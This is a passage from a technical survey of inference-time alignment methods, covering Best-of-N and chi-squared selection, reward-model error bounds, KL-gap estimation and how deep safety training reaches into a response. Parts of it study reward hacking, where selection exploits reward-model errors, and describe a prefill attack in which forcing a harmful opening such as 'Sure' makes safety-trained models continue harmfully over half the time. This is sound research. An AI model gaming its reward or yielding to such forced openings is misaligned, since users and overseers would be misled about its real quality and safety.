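A small N avoids these errors but misses good responses. With the best choice of N, the guaranteed regret of Best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate therefore improves the guarantee for Best-of-N only 100-fold. Best-of-N does better when the largest density ratio is small. If N is a logarithmic factor above that ratio, the regret is also proportional to ε, but with the largest ratio in place of C. For the bland model, the largest ratio is 19.9 and C is 4.61. For other pairs of policies, the largest ratio can be exponentially large while C stays moderate.

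Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, brings the chi-squared penalty to inference time. It has two steps:

1. Draw N responses and find the number λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) over the draws is 1.
2. Treat max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) as the density ratio and run rejection sampling on N draws. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

The result approximates the policy π̂ that maximises E_π[r̂] − ½β · χ²(π‖π_ref). A short calculation shows why this penalty suits a squared error. Because π̂ maximises the objective, its proxy reward falls short of that of π* by at most ½β · [χ²(π*‖π_ref) − χ²(π̂‖π_ref)]. Adding the error terms from the regret bound gives

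regret ≤ ε√χ²(π*‖π_ref) + ½β · χ²(π*‖π_ref) + [ε√χ²(π̂‖π_ref) − ½β · χ²(π̂‖π_ref)].

In the last bracket, the possible overestimate grows with the square root of the divergence, while the penalty grows with the divergence itself, so the bracket never exceeds ε²/(2β), however large the divergence. Choosing β = ε/√χ²(π*‖π_ref) makes the whole bound 2ε√χ²(π*‖π_ref), which is 0.38 for the bland model and 0.10 for the harmful one at ε = 0.1. This bound matches the lower limit up to a constant factor.

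The number of samples no longer appears in the bound, so drawing more of them cannot weaken the guarantee. The weight β depends on two quantities that developers do not know, but errors in β loosen the bound only moderately. A β four times too large or too small raises the bound from 2 to about 3.1 times ε√χ²(π*‖π_ref).

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, and MATH (competition mathematics). The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

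| Task | 1.4B reward model, chi-squared selection | 1.4B reward model, Best-of-8,192 | 7B reward model, chi-squared selection | 7B reward model, Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 | −5.6 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 | −5.6 | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Across all four reward models, chi-squared selection had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but the difference clearly exceeded the reported uncertainty only for the smallest reward model on GSM8K. The setup also gave chi-squared selection an advantage, because its β was tuned while N was fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because these answers are either right or wrong. The ideal policy is then π_ref conditioned on correct answers, so the largest density ratio equals C, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned Best-of-N is nearly optimal.

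### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block object to measuring the reward model by squared error. Doubling every score leaves the choice of Best-of-N unchanged but changes the squared error, and reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses, which determine an order more directly than a size. They propose the pairwise error ε_pw, which is the chance that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two draws from π_ref is better. If one of them records a tie and the other does not, the disagreement counts as half. For the flawed reward model,

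ε_pw = 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 + ½ × 2 × 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0109.

The first term covers pairs of one good response and one overrated response, and the second covers pairs of one ordinary bad response and one overrated response.

They measure quality by the win rate against π_ref, and their change of measure is simpler than Cauchy–Schwarz. A policy whose density ratios never exceed M has a pairwise error of at most M · ε_pw when its responses are compared with draws from π_ref. The ideal policy's ratios may exceed M, but capping them costs at most E_M(π*‖π_ref), the same quantity that sets the number of draws for approximate sampling. Up to constants and a logarithm, the regret of Best-of-N in win rate is therefore at most

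N · ε_pw + E_N(π*‖π_ref).

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat the minimum over M of M · ε_pw + E_M(π*‖π_ref) by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore nearly optimal for win rate.

For the bland model, raising M by 1 adds ε_pw to the bound and lowers E_M by 0.01, so selection improves the bound only if the reward model misjudges fewer than one pair in a hundred. One in a hundred is also the share of excellent responses in the bland model's output, so a reward model with a higher error rate could be wrong about all of them.

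Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block use the E_M penalty, under which the optimal policy samples from the best 1/M of the reference policy's responses. In practice, their method draws N responses and returns a random one from the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest scores. Its regret bound is E_M(π*‖π_ref) + M · ε_pw + 1/N, up to constants, which decreases as N grows. With the flawed reward model and M = 10, the top tenth contains all the overrated responses and nine-tenths of the good ones. As N grows, the chance of returning a good response approaches 90%, while for Best-of-N it falls to zero.

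### Why the two analyses disagree

The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of objective. Average reward depends on how much better one response is than another, while win rate depends only on which one is better.

Suppose π_ref gives ordinary responses with reward 0 in 99% of cases, useful ones with reward 0.2 in 0.5%, and brilliant ones with reward 1 in 0.5%. If the reward model swaps the scores of useful and brilliant responses, Best-of-N with many draws returns a useful one. The average reward is then 0.8 lower than with the correct scores. But the win rate against π_ref falls by only 0.005, from 0.9975 to 0.9925, because a useful response still beats the 99% of responses that are ordinary. The reward model's pairwise error is 0.00005, and its root-mean-square error is 0.08.

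The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues rely on cases like this, where the errors fall on rare responses with a high reward. Sriraman and Block point out that such errors barely affect the win rate, so the bounds do not apply to it. Conversely, if most responses have almost the same true reward, tiny errors can change their order, which lowers the win rate but barely affects the average reward. Partly for this reason, squared error is a poor guide to win rate, and Sriraman and Block construct cases where the win-rate regret of chi-squared selection is arbitrarily many times larger than that of their own method. When every reward is 0 or 1, win rate and average reward agree up to a constant factor, and so do the two analyses.

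Win rate seems the better objective for ordinary chat, where developers only have comparisons and the size of r* is partly an assumption. It is a poor objective when severity matters, because a mildly unhelpful answer and a lethal one have nearly the same win rate against π_ref if both rank near the bottom. Win rate also differs little among top-ranked responses, though this depends on the opponent. If the opponent always gives a brilliant response, a useful response never wins and a brilliant one ties, so the swap in the example lowers the win rate by 0.5 instead of 0.005. Sriraman and Block's bound also covers such opponents, but its reward-error term is then multiplied by the largest density ratio between the opponent and π_ref, which is 200 here.

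### Selecting less aggressively

Soft Best-of-N draws N responses and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), instead of always returning the top scorer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds its KL divergence from π_ref by

log(N/(1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R_max/β))).

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 1.94 at N = 100 and 2.00 at N = 10,000, and it never exceeds R_max/β = 2 for any N. The corresponding formula for Best-of-N gives 3.62 and 8.21 at the same two values of N. Smoothing therefore limits how far extra draws can move the policy.

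The paper's regret bound for Best-of-N depends on the largest reward error on any response. Its bound for the smoothed method instead uses a less extreme average that depends on β, but adds a term β · log(1/p), where p is the probability that π_ref gives a best response. The paper identifies conditions under which the smoothed method has the lower bound, but this does not show that its regret is lower. More direct evidence comes from the paper's experiment, which used Olmo-2 1B on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with a language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak reward model, Best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline.

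With the flawed reward model, smoothing only partly solves the problem. As N grows, soft Best-of-N approaches the tilted policy for r̂, which gives at most 34.6% good responses, compared with 0.7% for Best-of-500 and 72.5% for Best-of-23.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point at which true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. For Best-of-N with the flawed reward model, the threshold is N = 23. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and runs Best-of-(n + 1). If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from π_ref exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average score by at most 0.007.

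A developer can make any scores uniformly distributed by replacing each one with its rank among the reference policy's responses. This helps in the example because the overrated responses score twice as high as the good ones, and ranking discards the size of that gap. With ranks, Best-of-Poisson reaches 71.6% good responses at μ ≈ 23, and the tilted policy reaches 71.5%. Both still have a hacking threshold, so approximating the tilted policy closely does not protect against reward errors.

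Their main theorem states that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose score is between the 30th and 70th percentiles or above the 98th, and 0 for all others. Under Best-of-N, the average true reward is then 0.42 at N = 1, 0.44 at N = 2, 0.21 at N = 10 and 0.87 at N = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. For Best-of-N, the claim holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, as in the flawed example.

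Khalaf and colleagues rely on a single turning point to make the threshold easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses proxy and true rewards to search for the best N, μ or β, but it could stop at the wrong turning point if there are several. It needs true rewards for some responses, so it suits tasks where a slow but reliable check exists.

*Best-of-Tails* adjusts the selection rule for each prompt using the Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties with a parameter α that gives KL in the limit α = 1 and chi-squared at α = 2. The method raises α when it estimates that many responses score close to the maximum. A response with score r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to (1 + (α − 1) · r/β)^(1/(α−1)). With β = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 as α approaches 1, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

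The experiments used the same three benchmarks, three base models and up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-N and its soft version eventually lost accuracy, chi-squared selection levelled off early, and the adaptive rule reached higher peak accuracy than chi-squared selection. The paper's chi-squared formula omits the cutoff λ used by Huang and colleagues, so a response scoring 0.5 always keeps half the weight of one scoring 1. If the experiments used that formula, the missing cutoff may partly explain why chi-squared selection levelled off early.

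The adaptive rule also depends only on the distribution of scores. If two reward models produce the same scores but only one of them is accurate, the rule treats them identically.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) raises the reference policy to a power α, giving a target proportional to π_ref(y)^α · exp(r̂(y)/β). When α > 1, responses that are unlikely under π_ref become rarer still. In the flawed example, if each type is a single response, α = 2 raises the best achievable share of good responses only from 34.6% to 36.0%, because the good responses are also uncommon.

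The method, whose name stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", can also combine several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. An algorithm fits the weights on a small set of prompts with known true rewards. In an idealised yes-or-no task, the evidence each model gives for the correct answer is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. One model is right 69% of the time, and ten independent models are right 94% of the time. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are right only 75% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 76%.

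### Errors with heavy tails

The bounds above require the reward error to have a finite root-mean-square value, and most also assume bounded rewards. If large errors are not rare enough, selection by score stops working.

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error that does not depend on quality. The table shows the share of good responses among those with a proxy reward above a threshold t, for three error distributions. The last is a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1.

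| Error distribution | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 94.4% | 99.1% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Pareto, 1/t³ | 77.1% | 66.1% | 57.8% | 50.8% |

With normal errors, stricter selection finds better responses. With Pareto errors, a very high score is almost always due to a very large error, and the selected responses end up no better than random ones. Tails that shrink more slowly than an exponential, like this one, are called heavy. (*Best-of-Tails* uses the term differently, for prompts where many responses score near the maximum.)

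A small KL divergence from π_ref does not prevent a policy from exploiting such errors. Take the responses with an error above t, and let p be their probability under π_ref. Now build a policy that follows π_ref most of the time but, with probability δ, gives one of these responses instead. Since KL divergence is convex,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ δ · log(1/p).

The average error rises by at least δ · (t − m), where m is the average error under π_ref. For the Pareto distribution, log(1/p) is 3 log t, so for a fixed δ the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with t, while the minimum increase in error grows linearly. The table uses a KL limit of 0.01 and the largest δ this formula allows.

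| Threshold t | Share of changed responses, δ | Rise in average error | Chi-squared, χ²(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.72 | 233 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 362 | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |

In the last row, the average proxy reward rises by 362 while more than 99.9% of responses stay the same. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the objective E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) has no maximum for any β. The square-root limit on reward gain does not hold for tails this heavy, but a small KL divergence keeps the average error small when the errors are light-tailed.

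The damage to users depends on the KL limit. At a limit of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a bounded true reward falls by at most 7.1% of its range, so the main problem is that training appears to succeed without improving anything. At a limit of 5, the same construction with t = 1,000 lets the policy give the misjudged responses 24% of the time.

Sampling methods are less exposed to reward errors than training because their density ratios cannot exceed N. Under the Pareto distribution, the largest error among 1,000 draws averages about 13.5. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 from π_ref, but it is far less exposed to reward errors than the policy in the last row, whose divergence is at most 0.01.

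A language model has only finitely many responses of a given length, so the reward model's errors have a maximum, but the problem remains if the errors keep growing far enough into the tail. A test on a few thousand responses cannot rule this out, because the responses that matter may have a probability of one in a billion.

### What a chi-squared limit changes

A limit on chi-squared prevents this exploitation, as the chi-squared column shows. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error can rise by at most √χ²(π‖π_ref) times the standard deviation of the error under π_ref. That standard deviation is 0.87 for the Pareto distribution, so if chi-squared is at most 0.01, the average error can rise by at most 0.087, however large t is.

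A chi-squared penalty can also guarantee an improvement in true reward. As long as every response keeps a positive probability, the linear density ratio derived earlier can be written as

w(y) = 1 + c · (r̂(y) − m̂)/σ̂,

where m̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of r̂ under π_ref, and c = √χ²(π‖π_ref). The gain in true reward is the covariance of w and r* under π_ref, which equals

c · ρ · σ*,

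where σ* is the standard deviation of r* and ρ is the correlation between r̂ and r*, both under π_ref. So any positive correlation on ordinary responses becomes a real gain, even with heavy-tailed errors.

In the Pareto example, ρ and σ* are both 0.5, and c can reach 1 before the lowest-scoring responses would need a negative probability. The share of good responses then rises from 50% to 75%. For the flawed reward model, ρ is 0.83, σ* is 0.3 and c can reach 2.95, which raises the share from 10% to 83.3%, the best result found earlier for the chi-squared penalty. A weaker penalty removes the lowest-scoring responses and concentrates on the top scorers, so the formula no longer applies and the share of good responses starts to fall.

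Both results require the error to have finite variance. If the probability of an error above t falls only as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and limiting the chi-squared divergence no longer bounds the average error. A cap on the density ratio still works, because a policy whose ratios never exceed M has an average error of at most M times the average size of the error under π_ref, which is finite here. The top-1/M rule of Sriraman and Block imposes such a cap, as does Best-of-N with N ≤ M. The cap leaves a gap of E_M(π*‖π_ref) from the ideal policy, as it does for the capped policy in rejection sampling.

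## Estimating the gap from samples

To apply the bounds in the last two sections, a developer needs the value of a divergence between π* and π_ref. When the ideal policy π* is the tilted policy, the developer can estimate both KL divergences using only responses sampled from π_ref and their reward scores.

### Both KL divergences from one set of responses

In terms of Z, the earlier KL identities for the tilted policy are

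KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z,

KL(π_ref‖π*) = log Z − E_π_ref[r]/β.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref, so draws from π_ref can estimate it. They can also estimate E_π*[r] if each draw counts in proportion to exp(r/β). For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score each one, giving r_1 to r_N.
2. Compute a_i = exp(r_i/β) for each response. The average of the a_i is Ẑ, the estimate of Z.
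3. Divide each a_i by the sum of them all. The results are weights p_i that sum to 1.
4. Compute the plain average score r̄ and the weighted average R̂ = Σ p_i · r_i.
5. Estimate forward KL as R̂/β − log Ẑ and reverse KL as log Ẑ − r̄/β.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same forward-KL estimate to draw their frontier. To choose an answer, Faria and Smith add up the weights p_i of draws that share a final answer and return the answer with the largest total.

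In the binary example, π_ref gives a good response 10% of the time and exp(1/β) = 9. If one of ten draws is good, Ẑ is 1.8 and the good draw has half the total weight. The estimates, 0.511 and 0.368, equal the exact values because the sample has the same share of good responses as π_ref.

Since p_i = a_i/(N · Ẑ), the forward estimate also equals Σ p_i · log(N · p_i). This is the KL divergence of the weights p_i from equal weights of 1/N, and the reverse estimate is the same divergence with its arguments swapped.

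### How the estimates fail

A set of ten draws has a 35% chance of containing no good response. When that happens, all the weights are equal and both estimates are exactly zero. Averaged over many sets of ten draws, the forward estimate is 0.34 (the true value is 0.51) and the reverse estimate is 0.28 (the true value is 0.37).

The reverse estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, so the average of log Ẑ is below log Z even though Ẑ itself is right on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, derive the approximate shortfall for importance sampling. For draws from π_ref it is

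χ²(π*‖π_ref)/(2N).

In the example this is 1.78/20 = 0.089, close to the actual 0.086. They also warn against averaging the logarithms r_i/β instead of taking the logarithm of the average, because the resulting shortfall does not shrink as N grows. With draws from π_ref, this shortfall is log Z − E_π_ref[r]/β, which is the reverse KL.

Like the estimated frontier, the forward estimate from N draws cannot exceed log N, which it reaches when one draw has all the weight. With a thousand draws, the estimate is at most 6.91, even if the true forward KL is 20.

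Long before that limit, a few draws dominate the weighted average. The effective sample size measures this. It is 1/Σ p_i², the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative, and for large N it is close to N/(1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)). If rewards are normally distributed under π_ref, then 1 + χ² equals exp(2 · KL(π*‖π_ref)), so 10,000 draws lose their value quickly:

| Forward KL | 1 + χ² | Effective sample size of 10,000 draws |
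|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1,353 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 403 | 25 |
| 5 | 22,026 | below 1 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimate of the reward gain typically converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Both of their estimates converged more slowly when β was small, which they list as a limitation.

An estimate can stop changing as more samples are drawn and still be wrong. Suppose π_ref gives a good response once in 10,000 tries, rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The tilted policy gives a good response 69% of the time, and forward KL is 5.71. A thousand draws contain no good response 90% of the time. In that case the estimate is 0 from the first draw onward, and the effective sample size computed from the weights is 1,000, the maximum. If one good response appears, the estimate jumps to 6.43 and the effective sample size falls to 1.09. A low effective sample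 size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the weights don't account for responses that were never drawn.

### Better places to sample from

Sampling from a stronger model can make good responses more common. *DISA* uses reference models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and samples from the far larger Qwen3-235B. It weights each sample y by exp(r/β) · π_ref(y)/q(y), where q is the larger model's distribution, so the average weight is still Z.

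The correction adds noise. Suppose the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over a 500-token solution, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 6.7, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight by about 800. Wang, Chen and colleagues use eight draws per prompt, and with weights this uneven, one draw would usually dominate the estimate.

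They used Ẑ to train a model and judged it by the model's accuracy on mathematics and code, so their results do not show how accurate Ẑ itself was. They prove that the tilted policy remains a stationary point of training if the error in log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) similarly reports that estimating the normalising constant from 128 samples instead of 4 gave no clear advantage in training. But an error in log Z goes directly into an estimate of the gap.

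The gap can also be estimated with QAlign, which approaches the tilted policy by repeatedly rewriting part of a response. As 1/β increases from zero, reverse KL grows at a rate equal to the reward gain, so reverse KL is the area under a plot of reward gain against 1/β. Running QAlign at several values of β gives points on that plot without estimating Z, and the log N limit does not apply. In the binary example, the reward gain is 0 when 1/β = 0, 0.132 when 1/β = 1 and 0.400 when 1/β = 2.20. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.384, compared with a true reverse KL of 0.368. Forward KL is the final reward gain divided by β, minus reverse KL, so the estimate is 0.495, compared with a true value of 0.511. Each QAlign step keeps the start of the current response, so the method may take a long time to find good responses that begin differently.

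With a learned reward r̂, all these methods measure the gap to the tilted policy for r̂, not for r*.

### What coarse labels lose

Many evaluations have a grader's labels but no reward scores. These labels give a lower bound on the gap. The table shows this bound on forward KL for the bland and harmful models from earlier.

| What the grader records | Bland model | Harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate, excellent or harmful | 0.425 | 0.210 |
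| Harmful or harmless | 0 | 0.204 |
| Excellent or not | 0.425 | 0 |

A safety benchmark that records only harm measures almost all of the harmful model's gap, but it gives the bland model a perfect score even though that model's gap is twice as large.

The gap is much easier to estimate from coarse labels, however. If the ideal harm rate of 0.1% is known, a hundred graded responses give an estimate of 19% for the harmful model's rate, give or take 4 points, and of roughly 0.16 to 0.25 for the forward KL between the labels. Rare responses can't distort this estimate, because there are only two categories and both are common in the harmful model's responses.

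When harm is rare, estimating its rate from random responses requires grading many of them, and importance sampling can help here too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 1,000 samples from another distribution and reweighted them. The resulting harm rates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples on most requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. This comparison cannot confirm rates far below one in 10,000, because the ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful responses.

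### Splitting the gap across tokens

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging this sum gives the chain rule for any two policies π and π′:

KL(π‖π′) = Σ_t E_π[KL(π(·|y_<t)‖π′(·|y_<t))],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derives the rule in both directions and stresses that the earlier tokens must come from the first policy. Forward KL therefore needs beginnings written by π*, and reverse KL needs beginnings written by π_ref.

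If both models' next-token probabilities are available, we can compute each token-level divergence exactly, and the estimate needs no importance weights. This does not work for the tilted policy, because its next-token probabilities depend on the average of exp(r/β) over every possible continuation, which is as hard to compute as Z. Researchers instead measure the distance between a base model and its safety-trained version, which shows how much training has changed the model but not how far it still is from the ideal.

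The direction of the divergence matters a lot in this comparison. Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Sorry" otherwise. After "Sure" it gives harmful content 90% of the time, and after "Sorry" it always refuses. Two safety-trained models both begin with "Sure" only 1% of the time. After "Sure", the shallow model behaves exactly like the base model, while the deep model gives harmful content 1% of the time.

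| Model | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) | Harmful if the reply must begin with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2.22 | 3.82 | 90% |
| Deep | 2.25 | 7.26 | 1% |

KL(trained‖base) hardly distinguishes the two trained models. They rarely write "Sure", so the chain rule gives the divergence after that word a weight of 1%. In KL(base‖trained) the weight is 90%, because the base model usually writes "Sure".

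Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models resemble the shallow one. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models on 330 harmful instructions, and the token-level KL(trained‖base) was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training could therefore make the model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

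The beginnings in this experiment came from harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the plotted values are not terms of the chain rule and do not add up to a KL divergence between the two models. They still suit the question, because the chain rule's weights would almost remove the difference seen in the example, where the token-level KL(trained‖base) after "Sure" is 0 for the shallow model and 2.22 for the deep one.

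Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training changes so little beyond the first tokens. People rarely write training examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal seldom produces the harmful beginnings that training would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an argument about gradients. Under its assumptions, the base model's next-token probabilities at late positions barely respond to small changes in the network's parameters, so a training step mostly changes the probabilities at early positions.

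Later methods try to spread the change over more tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before it commits to an answer. The divergence between its safety-trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the token-level KL(trained‖base) stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. The average at each position covers only the responses that reach it, so the values at late positions describe only the longer responses.

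A high divergence at every position does not necessarily mean that a model has moved towards the ideal policy, since a model that produced gibberish would also show one. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports token-level divergences of around 5, and close to 8 at the later positions, between responses before and after its optimisation. If the chain rule applied to these values, twenty tokens would give a KL of about 100. Reproducing such a change by selecting among draws from the original model would be infeasible, because it would take at least exp(100) draws.

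Counting tokens can show where the two models still differ. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model. In the first three positions it found 45 for harmful prompts and 30 for harmless ones, and from the sixteenth position on it found 35 and 25. These counts are weak evidence of incomplete training. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so any change must leave some tokens more probable under the base model. The base model is also from Llama 3.1 and the chat model from Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

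Small divergences at each token can add up to a large divergence over a whole response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that if the token-level KL is at most ε at every step where two policies differ, the KL between whole responses is at most ε times the average number of such steps. With an ε of 0.01 and an average of 500 such steps, the bound is 5.

### Average and worst-case prompts

Averaging over many prompts reduces random error but not bias. If every prompt were like the binary example, ten draws on each of 10,000 prompts would give a precise estimate of 0.34 for the forward KL, when the true value is 0.51.

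The bias is largest on the prompts where the gap is largest. Suppose that forward KL is 0.1 on 990 prompts out of 1,000 and 12 on the other ten, where good responses are extremely rare. The true average is 0.219. With 1,000 draws per prompt, the ten hard prompts will probably produce no good responses, so their estimates will be near zero, lower than those for the easy prompts, and the average will come out at about 0.1. Even if a hard prompt did produce a good response, its estimate could not exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.91.

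A developer worried about misuse needs the worst case over prompts, because an attacker chooses the prompt. Experiments by Qi and colleagues show how far the worst case can be from the average. The chat version of Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to the 330 instructions. If these were a random sample of harmful requests, we could be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than 1% of such requests harmfully. But when the experimenters wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, more than 50% of the completions were harmful.

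We can treat an instruction and its forced opening as a new prompt. If the ideal policy always stops and refuses at that point, the average total variation on these new prompts is at least the share of harmful completions, so it is above 0.5. On the original instructions, the same lower bound is zero.

No finite test can establish the worst case, because there are too many possible prompts. A search for bad prompts gives only a lower bound on it, which rises as attackers get better at searching. Reporting the average for ordinary prompts, the average for a named set of attacks and the largest value found makes clear what each number measures.

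### Variational estimation

The estimates so far use either the density ratio or labels. Variational estimation needs only samples from the two distributions. For distributions P and Q and any function T that assigns a number to each response,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp(T)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The bound falls short of KL(P‖Q) by exactly KL(P‖Q_T), where Q_T is Q reweighted by exp(T) and normalised, so it is exact when T = log(P/Q) plus any constant. For the tilted policy, T = r/β has this form, and the formula becomes the forward KL expression at the start of this section. If T can depend only on a grader's label, the best bound is the KL divergence between the label frequencies under P and Q, which is 0.204 for the harmful model.

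For a general f-divergence, the bound is

D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)],

where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. By this definition, f(w) is at least w · T − f*(T) for every response, and averaging under Q gives the bound. The best T is f′(w), if f is smooth.

In practice, developers train a network as T and evaluate the bound on fresh samples, because a flexible network can memorise the training samples. The method could measure the gap to human demonstrators, since their recorded answers are samples from π*. For the other ideal policies, developers lack samples from π*.

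### Divergences estimated from preference data

Developers do have pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several training losses are variational estimates of a divergence between the two groups. These losses set T to β · log(π_θ/π_ref), or to a function of that quantity, where π_θ is the model being trained. KTO's minimum loss is 1 minus the total variation between preferred and rejected responses. BCO's is log 4 minus twice their Jensen-Shannon divergence, under the common definition that includes a factor of 1/2. The paper also introduces KLDO, which estimates the KL divergence. KLDO's gradient involves an average inside a logarithm, so small batches bias it, much as few draws bias log Ẑ. The method uses a moving average over batches to reduce this bias.

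These equalities assume the model can represent the best T for every prompt. More importantly, the divergence is between preferred and rejected responses, not between π* and π_ref. Suppose raters compare two responses drawn from π_ref, each response is either good or bad, and raters choose at random when both are the same. If π_ref gives a good response with probability p, the preferred response is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the rejected one with probability p². The total variation between them is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. If π* is π_ref conditioned on good responses, the forward KL between π* and π_ref is 2.30 for p = 0.1 and 0.11 for p = 0.9.

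*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar et al.) extends the approach to tasks that have reward scores but no preference pairs. Its "aligned" distribution contains only responses with above-average rewards, and its "unaligned" distribution only those with below-average rewards. The two share no responses, so the divergence always takes its largest possible value. The paper gives this value as f′(∞), but the maximum is actually f(0) + f′(∞), so the paper's value for total variation is ½ instead of 1. Either way, the value is the same for every model. Training with this method still improved on GRPO in mathematical reasoning.

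In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) use rankings of k responses instead of pairs. Responses near the top of each ranking count mostly towards the aligned distribution, and those near the bottom count mostly towards the unaligned one. With k = 2, the method reduces to the pairwise method. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the versions based on total variation and on the generator −log t ranked responses more accurately and generated better ones than earlier ranking methods.

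The theory assumes that the k responses are independent draws from one distribution and that no two are equally good. The density ratio between the aligned and unaligned distributions then depends only on a response's rank within that distribution. For k = 2, total variation is exactly ½ and KL is 1, whichever model wrote the responses and however good they are. The experiments violate the single-distribution assumption because the five responses to each prompt came from five models of different ability. A learned reward model then ranked them. A divergence estimated from those rankings would partly reflect how much the five models differed and would contain no information about how far any of them was from the ideal policy.
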